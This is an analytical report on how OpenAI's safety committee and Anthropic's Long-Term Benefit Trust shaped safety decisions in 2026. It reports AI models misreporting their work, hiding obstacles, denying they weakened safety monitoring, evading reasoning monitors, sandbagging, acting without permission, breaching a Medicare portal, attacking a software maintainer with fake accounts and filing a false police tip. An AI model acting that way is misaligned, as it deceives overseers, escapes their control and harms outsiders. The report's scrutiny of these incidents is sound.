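OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the attack and stopped all training on it, but never announced a Critical rating for it, a decision that drew little notice. Under OpenAI's rules, a model counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. Some safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had already reached that level, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI itself wrote that its agents had successfully attacked hardened systems. But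 about 700 agents took part, so the attack is weaker evidence of what a single model could do. The committee's view of the rating, if it had one, is unknown.

### Slowing down Astra

Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had no part in the Hugging Face attack. On the night of 6 August, after new tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. The next day it paused all internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, as it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the breach, and held back its largest planned run for longer.

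OpenAI wrote that these decisions brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it was holding back a model that it expected to be better than its competitors' best. This time the government does not seem to have asked OpenAI to act. According to a White House official cited in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

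Something other than the committee could still explain the pause. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had suitable safeguards, another escape so soon after the first would have been a disaster for the company, and many of its researchers were probably worried. The committee may have insisted on the pause or just heard about it in a briefing. OpenAI did not mention the committee when it announced the slowdown.

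On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it said only that the new requirements were in place. Two days is a short time for an outside body to review such evidence, though the committee may have been following the work all month.

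### Releasing Astra

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, four weeks after the slowdown began. According to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026), OpenAI said that the model surpassed Anthropic's best and came meaningfully close to AGI.

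OpenAI justified the release mostly by comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and OpenAI has other defenses behind the model itself. In another test, OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual protections, Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

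But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Like other recent models, it reasons in writing before it acts, and monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage.

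This weakened the protection that OpenAI had just chosen to rely on more heavily. After the Hugging Face breach, it had extended the monitoring of reasoning to far more of its tests and training, and it also monitored Astra's reasoning after release. OpenAI replied that the monitors are only a second line of defense, that Astra follows safety rules better than Sol, and that Astra had evaded the monitors mainly when testers instructed it to. This is a fair answer about today's risk, but it is less reassuring about a later model that might hide something without being told to.

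Not For Private Gain cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had used a technique that made Astra smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up some safety for performance. The mission-only clause would have let directors accept that trade to benefit humanity, but not to save money.

It is also unclear what standard Astra had to meet. The Preparedness Framework still contained no safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI had to judge whether its protections were sufficient without criteria set in advance. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards "at the moment of need". Outsiders did supply some evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and on the institute's tests of how easily Astra can be monitored.

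If the committee held its usual final review, its members knew about the Critical rating and probably about the weaker monitoring, and they allowed the release. They may have asked for some of the restrictions first. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcements of 7 August, 1 September or 3 September, so the public does not know whether the committee voted on the most dangerous model OpenAI had ever released.

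### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The release had first appeared to be only delayed. OpenAI had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

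Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in an interview for *The Wall Street Journal* why the company scrapped the release (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Compared with its predecessor, the model was less reliably honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing. The model was also better than earlier ones at long tasks and at writing, so the company gave up a product that customers would have wanted.

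The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of a release date, but it shows little about the Foundation, because the known account involves only researchers and managers. The researchers may have spoken up, and the managers may have listened, partly because the committee would have seen the same test results. OpenAI has not said whether the committee asked for the cancellation, agreed to it or heard about it afterward.

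GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. Its test results raise the question of what standard a model must meet for OpenAI to release it. OpenAI said at the launch that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file. The problem is similar enough to GPT-6.1's that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on it, "Blocker Deception". According to passages that Mowshowitz quoted from the card, the model was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests.

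OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two models differently. GPT-6.2's lapses may have been milder, and OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex greatly reduced them. A committee that had written down why GPT-6.1 failed could have checked GPT-6.2 against the same reasons, but any record of such a check is private.

### Later disclosures and outside assessors

OpenAI continued to disclose incidents during the autumn, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one June case, an agent broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

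On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents had then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

Disclosing an attack is a safety decision, because other companies and governments need to know about it to defend themselves. The date the committee learned of the Medicare breach is not public. If it knew in June or July, it could have demanded faster disclosure. If it learned only in September, OpenAI's managers had kept it as uninformed as they kept the Australian government.

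OpenAI has also given outsiders more access. In November 2025 it set out its approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which argued that independent assessments protect against blind spots. In early 2026 it gave METR more non-public information and more editorial freedom than in METR's earlier assessments, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The investigation of the Hugging Face breach followed in the summer, and the assessments from inside the company by METR and three other groups followed in November 2026.

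Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part in METR's early assessment. Google and Meta have no mission-holder, so a company can take this step without one. The November program went further. The committee may have pushed for it, but the public breach and the threat of a lawsuit from California would explain it just as well.

### The decisions side by side

"Probably" in the table means that Kolter's testimony or OpenAI's general rules suggest the answer, but nobody has confirmed it for that decision.

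| Decision | Committee informed? | Power to act? | Acted? | Outcome changed by the committee? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model delays that Kolter described (before May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with two formal requests and many requests for data | Probably the timing; effect on safeguards unknown |
| Pentagon contract (February 2026) | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 release (April) | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
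| Frontier Governance Framework (May) | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 delay (June–July) | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown; the government asked for the delay |
| Continuing and resuming cyber tests (27 June and 7 July) | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | No sign of it; the tests went ahead |
| Review and new controls after the breach (July–August) | Yes | Yes | Yes, it oversaw the review | Unknown |
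| Astra slowdown and restart (August) | Probably | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra release (3 September) | Probably | Yes | Unknown, but it did not stop the release | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation (28 September) | Probably | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra release (November) | Probably | Yes | Unknown, but it did not stop the release | Unknown |
| Outside assessors inside the company (November) | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |

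## Anthropic's safety decisions under the Trust

The Trust's only plainly visible acts are its choices of directors. While it was choosing them, Anthropic loosened its main safety policy, refused a demand from the Pentagon, kept a powerful model off the general market and admitted that its models had misbehaved on real websites. Zico Kolter has described the work of OpenAI's safety committee under oath, but no trustee has done so for the Trust's part in these decisions, so most of the evidence is indirect.

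### Four appointments and an empty seat

The Trust chose Jay Kreps for Anthropic's board in May 2024, Reed Hastings in May 2025 and Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. It probably also chose Chris Liddell, who joined in February 2026. Anthropic has not published how these four directors voted, so it is unclear whether their appointments changed any safety decision.

The Trust was slow to use its main power. In November 2024 it gained the right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors did not become a majority until Narasimhan's appointment 17 months later. Kreps resigned about a month later. His seat was still empty in late October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. The Trust's directors had therefore held a majority for about one of the previous 23 months.

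Recruiting difficulties could explain the delay in appointing directors. Good directors are hard to find, many candidates have business ties to AI, and the Trust often had only three members to search for them. But trustees who expected to overrule the managers would have wanted their board majority in place first. The empty seats suggest that the trustees either trusted the managers or thought they could influence them enough through advice.

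The Trust may also find the seat harder to fill than before. 凤凰网 confirms that employees can get the deciding vote on one "designated" Trust seat if the board's nominating committee refuses the Trust's candidate. It is unclear whether Kreps held that seat.

The choice of directors reveals little about safety. None of the four appointees is an AI researcher. In Anthropic's announcement of Narasimhan's appointment, Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said its role was to appoint directors who would balance the company's commitment to stockholders with its mission. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised Narasimhan for having spent years getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale". The managers liked the choice, so they might have made it themselves. An appointment they had opposed would be much better evidence of an independent owner.

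Narasimhan could still matter a good deal. He has spent his career working on medicines, which companies cannot sell until trials support them. In October he and Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, which is probably the Trust's best way to influence a release.

An early critic argued in the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* that directors of a public benefit corporation could fire a chief executive to benefit the public and win in court, but that Anthropic's general counsel apparently disagreed. The critic concluded that the Trust "won't provide a meaningful check on Anthropic in practice". No public evidence since then has clearly refuted this.

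### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the same month it announced the Trust. The policy sorted models into safety levels and tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. It also said its board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

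The main changes since then appear in the log that Anthropic keeps on its website.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Anthropic tests models every six months instead of every three, and admits four small breaches of the first version |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New thresholds for weapons development and for AI that automates AI research |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | The security standard for the next safety level no longer covers sophisticated insiders who might steal a model |
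| 3.0 (February 2026) | A complete rewrite that ends the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Anthropic clarifies that it may still pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Trust gains a right to regular briefings and some control over outside reviews |

The breaches Anthropic admitted in 2024 were minor. For example, it had finished one set of tests three days late. The May 2025 change is more troubling because Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

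Something similar happened in 2026. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it issued the rewritten policy.

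The research threshold is now much higher. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. A separate part covers sabotage by models that people rely on heavily.

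The rewrite split the old commitments into what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do and what it recommends for the whole industry, which it no longer promises to do alone. Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". It also publishes Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

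### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's caution helps only if the others are cautious too. If Anthropic paused while less careful companies continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but said it wanted to prepare for it. It promised to follow some of the stricter recommendations if it was confident that its main competitors were doing the same.

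Critics replied that the promise was valuable because it was unconditional. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares the 2023 policy to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering toward them. Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped it when it was worth hundreds of billions and a pause would have cost the most. *The Filing*, on thesythesis.ai, reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5.

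The dispute depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. If they would take Anthropic's customers and researchers, the company's argument for continuing is strong. But Anthropic makes some of the best models in the world, and its competitors are racing partly against it, so a pause at Anthropic might ease some of the pressure on them to move quickly. Paul Christiano, the former trustee, thought one developer could accomplish a good deal by slowing down on its own. Competitors can also use Anthropic's argument to justify continuing for as long as Anthropic does, so the argument has no natural end point.

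The rewrite also changed the Trust's role. Under the old policy, training was supposed to stop automatically if safeguards fell behind, and the trustees had nothing to decide. Now managers may go ahead, but the trustees must approve the Risk Report if the case for doing so relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* treats this as one of a few special oversight commitments. Another is outside review, which the February version required only if a model was "highly capable" (a very high bar) and Anthropic had heavily redacted the published report.

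The Trust probably knew about the rewrite, because Anthropic's earlier rule required the board to consult the Trust, and Anthropic calls its new governance commitments similar to the old ones. Being consulted did not let the Trust block the change, and its directors held three of the six filled board seats in February, so they could not have won a vote on their own. It is not public whether the trustees or their directors supported the change.

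### The dispute with the Pentagon

On 27 February, three days after the rewrite took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

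Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in an Associated Press article that the "real test" of Anthropic's commitments would come if the public benefit became costly. By that standard, the company passed a real test in February, when it gave up a customer and made an enemy of the administration that would later review its models.

The decision is much weaker evidence about the Trust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, publicly defended the two limits in his own name, and many employees agreed with him. thesythesis.ai asserts that the Trust said nothing during the dispute. A body that advises in private would naturally stay silent, but then there is no reason to credit the trustees with the outcome. The Trust had only three members at the time, though one, Richard Fontaine, is an expert on national security.

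thesythesis.ai also connects the Pentagon's ultimatum to the weaker safety policy, arguing that the Pentagon "captured the mission" before Wall Street could. The dates fit, but little else does. The rewrite covers catastrophic risks, not the two limits in dispute. Anthropic would also have needed months to prepare a new policy. And it refused what the Pentagon actually asked for.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

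In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was much better than earlier ones at hacking computer systems. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organizations, which used the model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but less evidence that the model was much better at discovering them. The danger was real, though some of the publicity exaggerated it.

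Restricting the model cost Anthropic sales, but it also had commercial advantages. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it, and Glasswing gave large customers access. Legal liability was another reason for caution, since criminals might have used Mythos to cause enormous damage. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it also gave the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group first. That two companies with different kinds of mission-holder took a similar step suggests a shared cause, such as the danger itself.

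Weinberg reported that the trustees often attend board meetings, so they probably knew about Mythos. They had no direct power over the release unless Anthropic relied heavily on the argument about competitors' models, which would have made no sense as a reason to withhold a model ahead of the trend. They could have advised the managers to restrict it, but no one has said they did.

On 29 April Anthropic changed its policy again. The Trust can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly. This is the only entry in Anthropic's log of policy changes that mentions the Trust.

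The change is the best sign that the trustees have influenced safety policy. They are the most likely to have asked for it, since managers seldom volunteer for more supervision. It also came in the month when directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board. But Anthropic may have been responding to criticism of the February version, or preparing its governance for the stock-market filing it submitted confidentially in June. Nobody has said publicly who proposed the change.

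The new right matters because the trustees have no staff and depend on the company's account of its models. If Anthropic claimed in a Risk Report that a model could not sabotage its developers' work, the trustees could ask an independent laboratory to check. It isn't clear whether Anthropic may refuse such a request or must delay the model in the meantime, and there is no public record of the Trust making one.

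### Releasing the same class of model in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. The company said in its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that new safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. A request for help breaking into a company's network, for example, might go to a model less able to help.

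The two months between the releases seem to have produced a real safeguard. It is harder to judge whether that was enough, because Anthropic was also under commercial pressure. It had just filed its confidential draft prospectus, and competitors were catching up with Mythos.

The Trust was in a weak position to object. Kreps had resigned the month before, so the Trust's directors no longer had a board majority, and Dario Amodei could break a tie.

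The trustees probably knew about the release, since briefings have been required since April. If Anthropic relied heavily on the argument about competitors' models, the trustees also had to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic has not publicly said which argument it used.

### Models that acted on real systems

In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its protections against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

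Anthropic's researchers then replayed the situation. Telling the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear when a model thinks the situation is real. Anthropic called the July conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

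The institute was running that test, but Anthropic had similar problems in its own tests. On 9 October it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

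Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had responded less strictly in early July, when it resumed cyber tests after finding a compromised server. But Anthropic had a warning that OpenAI had lacked, because the Hugging Face breach had become public on 21 July. If Anthropic suspended access only when it announced the decision, it had waited 11 weeks after that warning.

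Several pressures other than the Trust can explain the October disclosure. OpenAI had already published similar cases, and American and British officials were asking questions. Anthropic was also 17 days from making its prospectus public, and investors could sue if it hid such incidents from them. The Trust's advice may have mattered too, but no public evidence distinguishes its influence from that of these other pressures.

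### A resignation, and no public answer from the Trust

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first large stage of model training, resigned from Anthropic. After three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, he wrote in posts that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing toward superintelligence that could improve itself. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts within two days.

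Coxon's colleagues mostly did not dispute what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Colleagues called the posts "broadly accurate", and the company's alignment lead put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 percent (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

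In February, Anthropic had expanded its internal channels for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Those channels were little use for a complaint like Coxon's, because he objected to the race itself and the policy allows Anthropic to stay in it. Changing the company's direction is up to the board and the people who elect it.

The Trust is not known to have responded publicly. The trustees may have questioned Amodei privately, and a public statement could have frightened investors two months before the listing. But Anthropic said it had created the Trust for this kind of moment. A senior safety researcher had said that the company lacked a plan for a danger that its chief executive took seriously. The trustees could have asked for an independent review and published its conclusions without taking sides.

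In September the trustees could also fill three empty seats, two of the five on the Trust and one of the Trust's seats on Anthropic's board. In October they gave one of the Trust seats to the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. If they had shared Coxon's alarm, they would probably have given one of the three seats to an expert on the risk he described.

Outsiders could not force an answer because, according to Sharma, an investor or group can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes continuously for a year. People who bought stock in the November listing cannot meet that condition until late 2027.

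### Whether the founders would have done the same

The founders' belief that AI is dangerous explains most of Anthropic's costly decisions more simply than the Trust does. The founders run the company, wrote its first safety policy, chose the first trustees and have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In October the company said it would put 5 percent of its shares in a public benefit fund separate from the Trust, as Kahn reported. Founders with these views would probably have refused the Pentagon and restricted Mythos even if ordinary investors had elected the rest of the board.

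These decisions reveal little about whether the Trust has real influence, judged by the method of the previous sections. Suppose that each of three decisions (the Pentagon refusal, the Mythos restriction and the suspension of internet access) had a 90 percent probability with an influential Trust and an 85 percent probability without one. Together, they would raise someone's confidence that the Trust has real influence from 50 percent to only about 54 percent. The true effect is smaller because the same founders made all three decisions, so the evidence is not independent.

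The Trust was also slow to use its majority. If an influential Trust had a 30 percent chance of waiting 17 months and an uninfluential one a 60 percent chance, confidence that the Trust is influential falls to about 37 percent. Someone who thinks a strong but satisfied Trust would often wait might put the first number at 50 percent, and would return to their initial level of confidence.

Better evidence would come from a question on which the trustees and the founders disagree. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz pointed to two possible ones. The first is that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most advanced AI unless the whole industry does, although it will accept outside evaluators inside the company. The second is that its business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI, without which it expects to lose to its competitors. Many people who worry about losing control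 of AI would object to both, but the trustees have not publicly opposed either.

The founders also have a good reason to keep the Trust even if it never overrules them. They may change their minds under pressure, or leave and hand the company to people who care less about safety, and the Trust could then be important. Its record so far doesn't show whether it would act, because it has not yet faced that situation.

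### The Trust's record beside OpenAI's

"Probably" in the table means Anthropic's rules or reports about the trustees' habits suggest the answer, but nobody has confirmed it for that decision. "Weak" means the trustees could advise the managers and replace their own directors, but their directors could not win a board vote alone.

| Decision | Trust informed? | Power to act? | Acted? | Outcome changed by the Trust? |
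|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors (2024–2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though it left seats empty | Yes for the board's membership; effect on safety unknown |
| Rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Probably | Weak | Unknown | Unknown |
| Refusal of the Pentagon's demand (February) | Probably | Weak | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Restriction of Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Probably | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
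| New right to outside reviews (April) | Yes | Unclear | Unknown; it may have asked for the right | Unknown |
| Release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Probably | Weak, unless the Risk Report needed its approval | Unknown, but it did not stop the release | Unknown |
| Disclosure of incidents and suspension of internet access (by October) | Probably | Weak | Unknown | Unknown |
| Response to Coxon's resignation (September) | Yes | Yes, by speaking out or making appointments | No public answer | No sign of it |

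OpenAI's mission-holder has a slightly better record of intervening in safety decisions. Kolter swore that his committee formally asked for two delays and held up other models while it waited for data, and nothing comparable is public about the Trust. The committee could also halt a release itself, while the Trust's directors lacked a board majority for almost every decision in the table. The committee's greater power did not produce a clearly better result, though. OpenAI's tests ended in the attack on Hugging Face while the committee was in place, and outsiders still don't know what it did about Astra.

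The companies' own conduct is harder to rank. Anthropic gave up government business and restricted Mythos, but it also withdrew its promise to pause and left its models connected to the internet during tests. OpenAI slowed down Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1, but it resumed dangerous tests after a serious warning. At both companies, managers announced the costly decisions and gave reasons that did not mention the owner. The evidence also differs partly because Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's directors answer questions under oath, and nobody has yet put the same questions to Anthropic's trustees.
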